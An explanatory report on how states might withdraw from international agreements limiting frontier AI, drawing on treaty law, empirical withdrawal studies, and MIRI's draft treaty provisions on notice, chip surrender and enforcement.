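# Exit Clauses, Duration and the Cost of Withdrawal in International AI Agreements

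## How states leave treaties, and why it matters for limits on AI

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would commit governments to holding back the most capable AI systems. Researchers have published several proposals since 2023, often based on a compute limit, which caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Keeping such an agreement would cost governments something every year. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how these agreements might end, Finke (2026) assumes that the signatories expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, which they would give up in exchange for safety.

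A government that agrees to limit AI may be succeeded by one that doubts the risk, wants the economic growth, or suspects a rival of cheating. Finke expects governments to revise their views on AI faster than their views in other fields of policy. Most treaties have an exit clause, which sets whether, when and how a member may leave. Treaty designers have long faced the problem of how hard to make leaving, and AI makes that problem more difficult.

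### Leaving is not cheating

Withdrawal, which many treaties call denunciation, is a state's lawful and announced departure under the treaty's own rules. Breach is a violation of the treaty's obligations while they still bind the state. A government bound by a compute limit commits a breach if it secretly trains a system above the cap. If it instead announces its withdrawal, waits out the notice period (the time between the announcement and the end of its obligations) and then trains the same system, it acts lawfully.

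Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) distinguishes withdrawal from breach. States withdraw publicly but often hide breaches. A state that withdraws properly cannot face the treaty's tribunal or sanctions for ceasing to perform, and the remaining members gain no right to stop performing in return. They can deny the departing state the treaty's benefits or press it by means outside the treaty. Withdrawal also gives leverage. The United States left the UN's labour and cultural organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined. A legislature can cause a breach by refusing money or implementing laws, while a notice of withdrawal usually comes from the executive. Leaving openly normally harms a state's reputation less than a breach does, though Helfer thinks that abandoning a broad package of obligations can do more lasting damage than breaking one of them. The option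 to leave also works as insurance, which lets cautious governments promise more in the first place.

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the general code for how treaties begin, operate and end, a material breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend the treaty. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any one of them may suspend its own obligations. A treaty limiting AI would very probably be of this kind, because states would not want to keep to a cap that a rival had secretly dropped.

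Helfer asks why any government would leave a treaty publicly when it could cheat secretly with little risk of discovery. For AI, the answer depends on verification, because lawful withdrawal becomes more attractive as other states become more likely to detect a large secret training run.

### The default rules

The Convention supplies rules for cases a treaty's drafters did not settle. The United States has not ratified it, but American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as a statement of customary law on many points, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for the US Congress.

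Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Until its withdrawal takes effect, the state must keep meeting its obligations and may revoke its notice. It remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

Article 56 covers treaties that contain nothing about termination or exit. A member may not leave such a treaty on its own unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

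The wording about a treaty's "nature" was a compromise. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces it to a disagreement within the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the Commission on the subject, had proposed that treaties of commerce, military alliance and technical or scientific cooperation permit exit, while treaties of peace, disarmament and boundaries run indefinitely. An AI agreement could fall into either group. A cap on training resembles disarmament, a pact to share safety research resembles scientific cooperation, and a real agreement might well contain both. Leaving out the exit clause would therefore be more likely to cause a legal dispute than to make the agreement permanent.

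North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the omission was deliberate, since an accompanying protocol did allow withdrawal, and that the rights belonged to the country's people whatever their government did. The UN Secretary-General said North Korea needed every other party's consent to leave, and Denmark refused in writing. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the Covenant.

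Other governments have left treaties that had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They came back within a few years, and often paid part of the dues for the period of absence. A temporary absence is tolerable for a health organisation, but a few years outside a limit on AI might be all that a government wanted.

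The remaining way out, Article 62, applies narrowly to a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that the most likely AI case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members. That argument would probably be hard to win, because proposals for AI agreements, including Finke's, already discuss non-members catching up. A state invoking Article 62 must also notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must all seek a peaceful settlement.

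### Six types of exit clause

Most treaties replace these defaults with their own terms. Helfer distinguished six types of exit clause, using handbooks that international organisations publish for treaty drafters. The examples below come partly from his later work and partly from well-known treaties.

1. A member may leave at any time. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 allow this on a year's notice, though notice given during a war has no effect until peace.
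2. No member may leave for a fixed number of years. The Paris Agreement on climate change bars notice of withdrawal for the first three.
3. Members may leave only at fixed intervals. Conventions of the International Labour Organization typically open a one-year window every ten years.
4. Members may leave only on a single occasion, which a date or an event defines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed exit only if a party decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.
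5. A state leaves automatically when it ratifies a later treaty. Some revised conventions of the International Maritime Organization replace their predecessors this way.
6. The treaty has no exit clause, as with the civil rights covenant that North Korea tried to leave.

### What a drafter can adjust

Within these types, drafters have several choices to make, including whether a departing state must give reasons. Most clauses require none, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many contain an extraordinary-events clause like the one in the missile treaty, which lets the departing state judge for itself whether such events have occurred but requires it to explain its decision publicly.

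Notice periods are most often six or twelve months. Drafters can add an initial lock-in period during which no member may give notice. They can also set a fixed term, after which the agreement ends unless the parties renew it. The International Coffee Agreements ran for five to seven years on the expectation that members would then renegotiate. Finke points out that if an AI agreement has a fixed term, developers confident that it will lapse can spend its final period preparing to scale up, so the limits might have to cover preparation too.

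A survival clause keeps some treaty obligations in force after a state withdraws. Without one, the Vienna Convention releases the state from further performance on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Helfer notes that treaties protecting foreign investment often extend that protection for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. An AI agreement could in principle extend data centre inspections in the same way.

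Penalties can also come from outside the treaty. Issue linkage ties membership to benefits or penalties in another field, such as trade, and a snapback automatically restores earlier sanctions if a party stops meeting its obligations. Helfer observes that few treaties outside trade include a credible threat of sanctions, so a state that leaves usually loses benefits, damages its reputation and faces pressure from elsewhere. Linkage can also push states to leave treaties. In the mid-2000s the European Union demanded that countries seeking membership end their investment treaties with the United States, and later settled for amendments.

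Each of these settings involves the same trade-off. If leaving is too easy, governments will leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, will invest less in the agreement. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and those that do may cheat when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Finke thinks the point at which members start cheating would come early in an AI agreement if no member could shut down another's chips, because reputation would then be the main thing keeping them in compliance.

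### The forms an American promise can take

The United States leads in AI development, so the legal form of its commitment matters to other countries. Under international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, but US law uses the word only for agreements made through one of several procedures. Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the country's international agreements have been made in other ways.

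- A Senate-approved treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.
- A congressional-executive agreement is one that both houses of Congress authorise by ordinary legislation. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form.
- A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.
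- A political commitment is an undertaking that does not bind the country under international law, though it may carry moral and political weight. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral understanding on responsible military use of AI among recent examples.
- An ordinary statute is an Act of Congress that makes domestic law and promises nothing to other states. Congress could limit AI training this way with no international agreement at all.

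According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, Congress may override an existing treaty or congressional-executive agreement in domestic law without withdrawing from it, but doing so puts the United States in breach towards its partners. American courts therefore try to read the statute and the agreement as compatible. Whether a president may send a notice of withdrawal without Congress is a separate dispute.

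### What is unusual about AI

AI capabilities change quickly by the standards of treaty-making. The best score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. By its count, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure from Stanford's AI Index that puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Whether measured in months or in scores, these leads are small enough that a government could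 lose one within an ordinary notice period.

What an AI treaty forbids may also be quick to build. Finke considers a case where a lagging non-member acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building the data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large power station, will take twelve. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that members can respond in time. About 72 per cent of 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. Finke's recommendation assumes that members cannot detect a non-member's build-up in advance, and it works better for a state leaving in self-defence than as a restraint on one leaving to race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from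 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require twelve months' notice.

A sudden exit may become more dangerous the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop at their current levels of AI capability. The visible gap between their best systems stays fixed. But because both keep installing computing hardware, the follower's catch-up time, meaning how long it would need to reach the leader's frozen position if it broke out, falls steadily and approaches zero in the model.

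A state that withdraws lawfully and then develops AI as fast as it can gives its rival a warning equal to the notice period plus the time it needs to catch up, while a state that cheats gives at most the catch-up time. As the pause goes on, the warning from cheating shrinks towards zero but the notice period stays the same, so the temptation to skip the exit clause grows. How much this matters depends on what counts as winning. When the paper's model runs a 36-month pause that the follower ignores from the start, the follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches a higher target level first, in month 39.6.

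## What studies of past withdrawals have found

Legal scholars and political scientists have compiled several datasets of treaties and of the states that left them. These datasets are good evidence of how often governments leave, but weaker evidence of which exit terms keep a government in and what it loses by leaving, the two things drafters of an AI agreement would most like to know.

### How often states leave

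Helfer made the first comprehensive count of treaty withdrawals in 2005. Between 1945 and 2004, states withdrew 1,547 times from multilateral treaties on the United Nations register and ratified such treaties 32,021 times. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties made after 1945, 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member. The rate of withdrawal relative to all ratifications up to that point held steady or fell slightly over about fifty years.

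Withdrawals are uncommon but happen regularly. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member. At least one state had left 37 of the 265 treaties from 1945 to 1949 (14 per cent). Helfer suggests that treaties may have an average shelf life, though older treaties have also had more time for states to leave.

These totals combine very different acts. Some withdrawals happen because a foreign ministry is clearing out agreements that no longer matter, or because a state has moved to a revised version of the same treaty. In *Damaged Relations* (2023), Schmidt tried to separate out the contentious cases. Of the 1,430 withdrawals in the UN register for 1945 to 2010, Schmidt classed only 572 as unilateral exits, where one state leaves while others remain bound. States made 74,255 ratifications over the same period,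 or about 130 for every unilateral exit.

Withdrawals from international organisations show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief drawing on their 2025 book, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, mostly from news archives. That is three or four a year, and the rate has not risen. They attribute the impression of a surge partly to press coverage of threats to withdraw, about 90 per cent of which governments never carry out.

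Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal as a bargaining move that governments usually try after votes, money and ordinary diplomacy have failed. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union. It won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members. They are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, because their bargaining position will only get worse, while a rising state has reason to wait. The study found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism.

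A long pause in AI development could put the leading country in the position of a declining power. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time the follower needs to catch up keeps shrinking while the pause lasts, so a leader considering withdrawal would have reason to leave early. The parallel is loose, because a state can lose its lead in one technology without losing power in general.

### The exit terms that states choose

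Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a fixed term. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements do, and just over half of the environmental ones. In the book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos reports that 70 per cent of the sample have withdrawal provisions. Escape clauses, which let a member set an obligation aside for a time without leaving, appear in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or fixed term.

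A permanent AI treaty with no right to withdraw would therefore require a commitment that states rarely make. An escape clause would be a poor substitute for an exit clause. A country can return to a fishing quota after setting it aside for a year, but it would keep any AI system it trained while a compute limit was set aside.

More than half of the notice periods in Koremenos's sample differ from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016). *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) examined 86 agreements, apparently the sample behind Finke's figure on notice periods. It found longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, meaning that members have an incentive to defect from cooperation. The reasoning is that one state's early withdrawal reduces what the remaining members gain.

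An AI agreement would have an acute enforcement problem, so drafters who followed the usual pattern would choose a long notice period, probably well beyond Finke's four months. But Koremenos and Nau's finding concerns the terms governments choose, and it does not establish that long notice keeps states from withdrawing.

Exit terms can at least determine when a country leaves. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The lock-in period and a year's notice kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and it was out for only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim (2024) argue in *Never Let Me Go* that the exit clause muted the effect of the withdrawal. This was partly because the lock-in and notice together lasted almost as long as a presidential term, and partly because the government had little to gain by ignoring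 them. A government that wanted to train a forbidden AI system would have more reason to break the rules than to wait until it could legally leave.

Huikuri and Shim studied 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. For each treaty, they calculated how many years it would bind a party that gave notice the day after ratification. Some treaties allow exit at any time. Others bind the parties for five years to several decades, and the strictest allow withdrawal only during a short window and renew automatically if neither party uses it.

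The country exporting capital usually has more say over these terms. It wants to bind the government receiving the investment, but the same clause binds the exporter too. This matters most to democracies, because they expect their own policies to change. Huikuri and Shim found that democratic exporters' treaties bound both sides for longer when the receiving country was less democratic. They detected no such effect when the exporter was an autocracy.

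An American government negotiating an AI agreement with China would have the same incentive to seek a long lock-in, but it would give up more to get one. Investment treaties mainly constrain the country that receives the capital, whereas a compute limit would constrain the United States at least as tightly as China.

### Why a fixed term can make a promise more credible

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that under common conditions a fixed term makes a treaty's promise credible, even though a permanent treaty looks like a stronger promise than a five-year one. The essay is a reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had concluded that Senate-approved treaties are more reliable than executive agreements because they stay in force longer. Koremenos objects that many agreements end because the parties planned for them to end. She thinks researchers should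 measure how long the cooperation lasts, even if it takes place through a series of short agreements.

She argues that events nobody could foresee or control may change how much each party gains or loses after signing. Under an indefinite agreement, some party is then likely to be stuck with a bad bargain and have a strong reason to break it. Over a few years the range of possible changes is smaller, so each party can expect that keeping the terms to the end will be worthwhile for itself and for the others. When the term ends, they renegotiate based on what has changed.

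Koremenos's main example is the coffee agreements. The 1962 agreement set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Members reallocated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the first agreement to 30.8 per cent under the last. She also thinks it quite likely that the United States, which joined for Cold War reasons, would have refused an indefinite agreement.

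Koremenos had developed the idea formally in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which predicts that states will use fixed terms more when uncertainty is higher and when they are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are costly to use. Her random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions. By her coding, 60 per cent of the agreements in the sample face high uncertainty about the future. The results are good evidence of how governments reason when they draft agreements, but weaker evidence that fixed terms make cooperation last, since the governments that chose them may also have been the ones most willing to renew.

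AI fits the theory's conditions well. Nobody can be confident how dangerous a given level of capability will prove or which country will lead in five years. A compute limit could also fix countries' current ranking, much as the coffee quotas did, and a country that expects to overtake the others will resist a permanent limit.

The analogy fails when an agreement expires. When a coffee agreement lapsed, exporters risked lower prices and could negotiate another. If an AI agreement lapses, one party may use the gap to build what the agreement forbade, and there may be nothing left to renegotiate. Koremenos's argument is about the gains from adjusting terms, and her examples hardly involve the danger of a period without any. A partial remedy could be to renew the limits automatically, as some investment treaties do, unless a party gives notice in time. That would prevent an accidental lapse but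 would not stop a determined government from leaving.

### Whether strict terms keep states out

The right balance between easy and hard exit can change over a treaty's life. Helfer points out that a strict exit clause at the outset screens out states that are not serious about complying. Once the treaty is running, a lenient clause gives a struggling member a lawful way out when it might otherwise violate the treaty habitually.

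One study supports the claim that easy exit attracts members. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where a majority can outvote a member than where every decision needs unanimity. They argue that a weak state without a veto will join only if it can leave when stronger members change the policy against it. On this account, the stronger members hold back because they know weaker ones can leave, so an exit clause can restrain behaviour even if nobody ever invokes it. Smaller countries would have the same worry about an AI agreement whose leading members could tighten the limits or redistribute the benefits by vote.

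Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, focusing mainly on signatures from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. The stricter exit term seems to have attracted members in this case. Each country is tempted to let others bear the effort of protecting the environment, so a country thinking of joining may welcome a clause that stops its partners from leaving suddenly, even though the clause binds it too.

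States were also more likely to sign an agreement when its withdrawal clause resembled ones they had signed before. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same advisers work on many treaties, and either like to see their earlier choices confirmed or have grown used to them. If that is right, an AI agreement might gain some signatures by using a withdrawal clause that foreign ministries already know.

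It is doubtful how far the result on notice periods would hold for AI. Agreements with long notice periods may attract signatures for other reasons, and the stakes in environmental agreements are much lower. Peacock and colleagues think a 24-month notice period is little more burdensome for a state than a 12-month one. But for a government that fears losing a lead of some seven months in AI, an extra year of notice would be a heavy burden. It would also be valuable protection against a rival's sudden exit, and the environmental evidence doesn't show which consideration would matter more.

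### What leaving costs

Schmidt's study is the most careful attempt to measure what a state loses by leaving. One exit can prompt others, so Schmidt kept only the first unilateral exit from each treaty, leaving 222 exits. Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the departing state's existing treaties another state ratifies each year.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how this number changed among the treaty's remaining members with how it changed among similar states outside the treaty. The outsiders' change represents what would have happened without the exit, so subtracting it from the members' change gives the effect of the exit. Schmidt matched members with outsiders that had similar power, a similar level of democracy, and a similar record of trade and cooperation with the departing state in the four years before it left.

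The published version of Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* reports that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it over seven years. The fall was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four. To check whether relations were already worsening, Schmidt reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop before the real date.

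States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. If leaving harmed a state's general reputation, as is commonly thought, they should have reacted too, because every government can see a withdrawal. Schmidt attributes the loss to damaged relations with the remaining partners, who were left with an abandoned promise and its practical consequences.

The effect is modest. In Schmidt's illustration, the 25 members of an average treaty would have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years without an exit but make 339 after one, or roughly one fewer treaty per member. The measure also counts a minor technical agreement the same as a major one. But the 222 cases include departures that hardly anyone minded, and the UN register omits states that stopped complying without giving notice. Schmidt expects both to bias the estimate towards zero.

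Cooperation in other fields fell more when the departing state was a major power and when the treaty had at least 20 members. It also fell more after exits from economic or security treaties than after exits from human rights or environmental treaties. The drop was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leaders, so a later government that regrets the withdrawal may still face reduced cooperation.

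An American or Chinese exit from a widely ratified AI treaty would have the features associated with a larger effect in past withdrawals. Since only fellow members reacted to those withdrawals, including many states in the treaty, even ones with no frontier developers, should strengthen the reaction to an exit. In an agreement between two countries, only one other member could react.

Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that a state's withdrawal from a treaty speeds up reform of that treaty, as the remaining members adapt, but slows reform of similar treaties with comparable memberships. The slowdown is larger than the speedup.

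Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude that both governments and markets see a state that leaves as a less reliable partner. About half the states that leave an organisation later return to it, often after a change of government at home or reforms in the organisation. They advise the remaining members not to treat an announced withdrawal as final, because the usual waiting period of six months to a year leaves time to negotiate.

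International organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) attributes this to the fact that, on average, no single member is critical, though their later brief adds that losing a founding member raises the risk of the organisation's death. These findings offer little reassurance about an AI agreement, because the United States and China have the leading developers, and either one's departure would remove much of the reason for the other to stay.

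### Why the price of leaving an AI agreement is hard to estimate

Governments choose when to leave, and this biases every estimate of the consequences of leaving. A government that expects severe retaliation stays in, so it never appears among Schmidt's 222 cases. Most of the states that did leave had judged that leaving was worth the consequences. The 7.9 per cent figure describes the reaction to their departures, and a state that stayed might have faced a much harsher reaction if it had left. Schmidt's matching cannot correct for this, because it compares members with outsiders after actual exits.

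Threats are hard to interpret for the same reason. If governments drop 90 per cent of their threats because leaving would do them too much harm, exit terms and reputation are strong deterrents. If they drop them because the threat won a concession, or because they only meant to impress voters, the figure is weak evidence of deterrence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give examples of successful bargaining, but the total does not show how often each reason applied.

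Another difficulty is that few of the exits were from security treaties. Only 9 of the 222 were, compared with 121 from economic treaties, 77 from human rights treaties and 39 from environmental treaties, with some treaties in more than one group. Schmidt had too few security exits for a separate statistical analysis and instead examined France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO treaty on the status of forces. Fellow members ratified fewer treaties with France after the withdrawal, but ratifications had recovered by 1972.

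Few treaties in any of these datasets restrained a technology that governments expected to decide their wealth or military power. Having one fewer treaty with each partner is a small loss compared with the lasting rise in growth that Finke assumes a government would give up by staying. Reputation would have to matter much more than it has in the average case to keep such a government in a treaty.

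These studies exclude two-party treaties. Helfer left them out partly because one state's withdrawal ends the whole treaty, and Schmidt because the UN register rarely shows which side ended a treaty. An agreement between only the United States and China would be such a treaty, and its closest precedents are the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow.

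## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft: a year's notice and surrender of the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* copies the exit wording of those arms control treaties and adds a condition. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and found no ready precedent for the added condition. The agreement would stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone could do so safely, which they think might take decades.

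Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and inspects those above 10²². The ban's threshold is slightly below the computing used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. An earlier version of the draft accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and appears on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both versions put their exit terms in the four paragraphs of Article XV, which differ only in who supervises a withdrawal.

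### The terms of Article XV

The article gives the agreement unlimited duration, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Scher and colleagues want the halt to end one day. Their suggested conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and strong controls on misuse. But the limits would not lapse automatically when those conditions were met. Ending them would take an amendment, which in the later version requires the agreement of every member of the governing council. The drafters see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It also means that a government convinced the danger has passed, or never existed, must persuade its main rival or leave. Under the fixed terms that Koremenos recommends, such a government could wait for the next renegotiation.

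A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same test. Unlike many arms control treaties, the article does not require the member to explain what those events are. A president who believed that the limits were badly damaging the economy could therefore meet the test without giving that reason.

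Unusually, the departing state must help the others certify during the notice year that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its covered chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets", such as equipment for making advanced chips, out of its territory and into approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

These categories are broad. A covered cluster is any linked or co-located set of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common data centre chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The draft's definition of advanced chips includes those made with processes of 28 nanometres or finer, which are also used to make the processors in ordinary phones and computers. Read literally, the article would strip a departing state of most of its modern chip industry as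 well as its AI data centres. It makes no exception for military or intelligence computers.

A survival clause lets a departing state keep its assets but holds it to some continuing duties. Article XV requires the state to surrender the assets while it is still a member, so the agreement relies less on the state keeping its promises after it leaves.

The last paragraph keeps a former member exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII if credible evidence shows that it is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence.

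### What changed between the versions

The drafters rebuilt the institutions around Article XV after the book's version, and this changed how the exit terms would work.

| Provision | The book's draft | The later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | By majority on most matters | By consensus |
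| Who approves the destination of surrendered chips | A new international agency | The council |
| Who can block an amendment | Any member state | Only a council member |
| Who approves sales of chipmaking equipment between members | The agency | The whole council |
| Cap on chip production | No | Yes |
| Power to switch off chips remotely | No | Yes |

The later arrangement could let a departing council member obstruct the surrender of its own chips. If the United States gave notice, it would keep its council seat for the following year, because the article on the council has no rule for suspending a departing member. The council acts by consensus, so the United States could reject every proposed custodian for its chips and veto the approved methods for disabling them. A Chinese withdrawal would raise the same problem. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids most of this because its agency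 answers to a council on which no single country has a veto.

Smaller countries have the opposite problem, because the later version lets the council amend the agreement without their consent, and their only remedy is to leave and give up their chips. This may keep them from joining, if Daßler and colleagues are right that weak states want a way out when others can outvote them. The later version gives small members less say than the book's draft did, but still makes them give up as much to leave.

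### Protective Actions as a cost of leaving

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing or about to develop superintelligence may take steps to stop it, including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action for compliance. Members promise not to retaliate against such measured actions.

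The definitions in Article II lower the standard of evidence by presuming that any training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence unless the coalition has authorised it. The presumption would cover a former member that used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a commercial model for translation or office work.

Scher and colleagues deliberately wrote the threat of force into the text, though most agreements leave such threats implicit. They argue that deterrence works better when everyone knows what will trigger a response, and that explicit conditions make the power to use force harder to abuse. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, presents orderly withdrawal as one of the agreement's alternatives to military conflict. On this view, Article XV lets a state leave without being attacked if it proves that it is harmless.

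### Keeping breakout slow

The exit terms depend on other articles that control how much a member could do if it dropped the limits. Breakout time, the time a member would need to build what the agreement forbids, is very short for a country with large data centres. The drafters calculate that 16 H100 chips at half their full speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, a site with 100,000 such chips would reach that level in under three hours and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

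Article V therefore requires members to put every covered cluster in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement's start. They must update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Consolidation makes a breakout easier to see and gives other states a target, which the drafters count as a deterrent, but it does not in itself lengthen breakout time.

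Article VI requires factories that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips, and the later version also caps production. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how the follower's catch-up time shrinks, and a cap would slow that shrinking.

Members may normally sell AI chips to one another, but approval to sell chipmaking equipment depends on the risk that the buyer will divert it or withdraw from the agreement. A country that seems likely to leave would therefore have trouble acquiring the factories that would make leaving worthwhile. A member that threatened to withdraw as a bargaining move would also risk losing access to equipment. An unwelcome side effect is that a member could lose access because its opposition party had promised to leave.

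Breakout time depends on technical knowledge as well as hardware. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year, so Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. Article XV cannot remove that knowledge from a departing state, whose scientists could resume restricted research on small, unmonitored clusters as soon as it left, subject only to the threat of Protective Actions.

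Scher and colleagues considered a harsher approach of shutting down the chip supply chain and destroying existing chips everywhere. A country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout. They rejected this because they think states can track chips and verify their use, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Article XV applies much the same treatment, but only to a state that withdraws.

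### Hardware barriers that the drafters left out

Everything in Article XV depends on the departing state's cooperation. The commentary on the article describes devices that would work without it.

- American and Chinese officials could install shut-off devices in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's.
- Factories could build locks into all new AI chips, which would then run only while several states kept renewing their approval. If a country withdrew, the others would stop renewing.
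- Members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

Scher and colleagues explain only briefly that they left these out to keep the draft to minimal methods of deterrence. Their distinction is not entirely clear, because the later version lists remote deactivation among its possible verification tools. The council could disable chips whose use it cannot verify, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block action against its own chips. By contrast, a mutual shut-off device would let one country act alone.

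Finke expects early cheating because nobody would have the power to shut data centres down. Working shut-off devices would therefore change the incentives more than any wording about notice. A government that refused to surrender its data centres would lose the use of them anyway, so breaching the agreement would gain it little more than leaving lawfully.

The technology is not ready, however. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimates that controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and the drafters accept this estimate. They think fitting the controls to existing chips might then take another year or two, provided states were already tracking those chips. If only new chips had the controls, a state could still use its existing chips for a breakout.

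The devices also create dangers. A rival could use a shut-off device in a crisis unrelated to AI, and a third party might learn to trigger it. Infrastructure held abroad depends on the host country, which would come under pressure from both sides. A country that relied on AI for its economy or armed forces would be giving its main competitor the power to disable them.

### What lawful exit offers

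A government with large data centres might want to build what the agreement forbids. If it withdraws lawfully, it must hand over or destroy its data centres and chip factories, and it loses the AI services that members may keep running on their monitored chips. By the end of the year it is further from its goal than when it gave notice. Staying in is better for it than withdrawing lawfully, so its choice is between staying in and breaking the agreement.

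For an open breach, the government would only need to expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already has. The other members would not get a year's warning, and the arithmetic above suggests they might have only days or weeks to respond. The government could also give notice and then refuse to surrender anything. Article XV sets no timetable within the year, so the government could delay until the last month while preparing its training runs.

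The states that could use the clause as written are those with few chips to lose, or those that object to the inspections and research controls more than to the cap, and their departure would matter least. Helfer's argument that a lenient exit gives a struggling member an alternative to habitual violation does not apply here, because a powerful member would not want the exit the draft offers.

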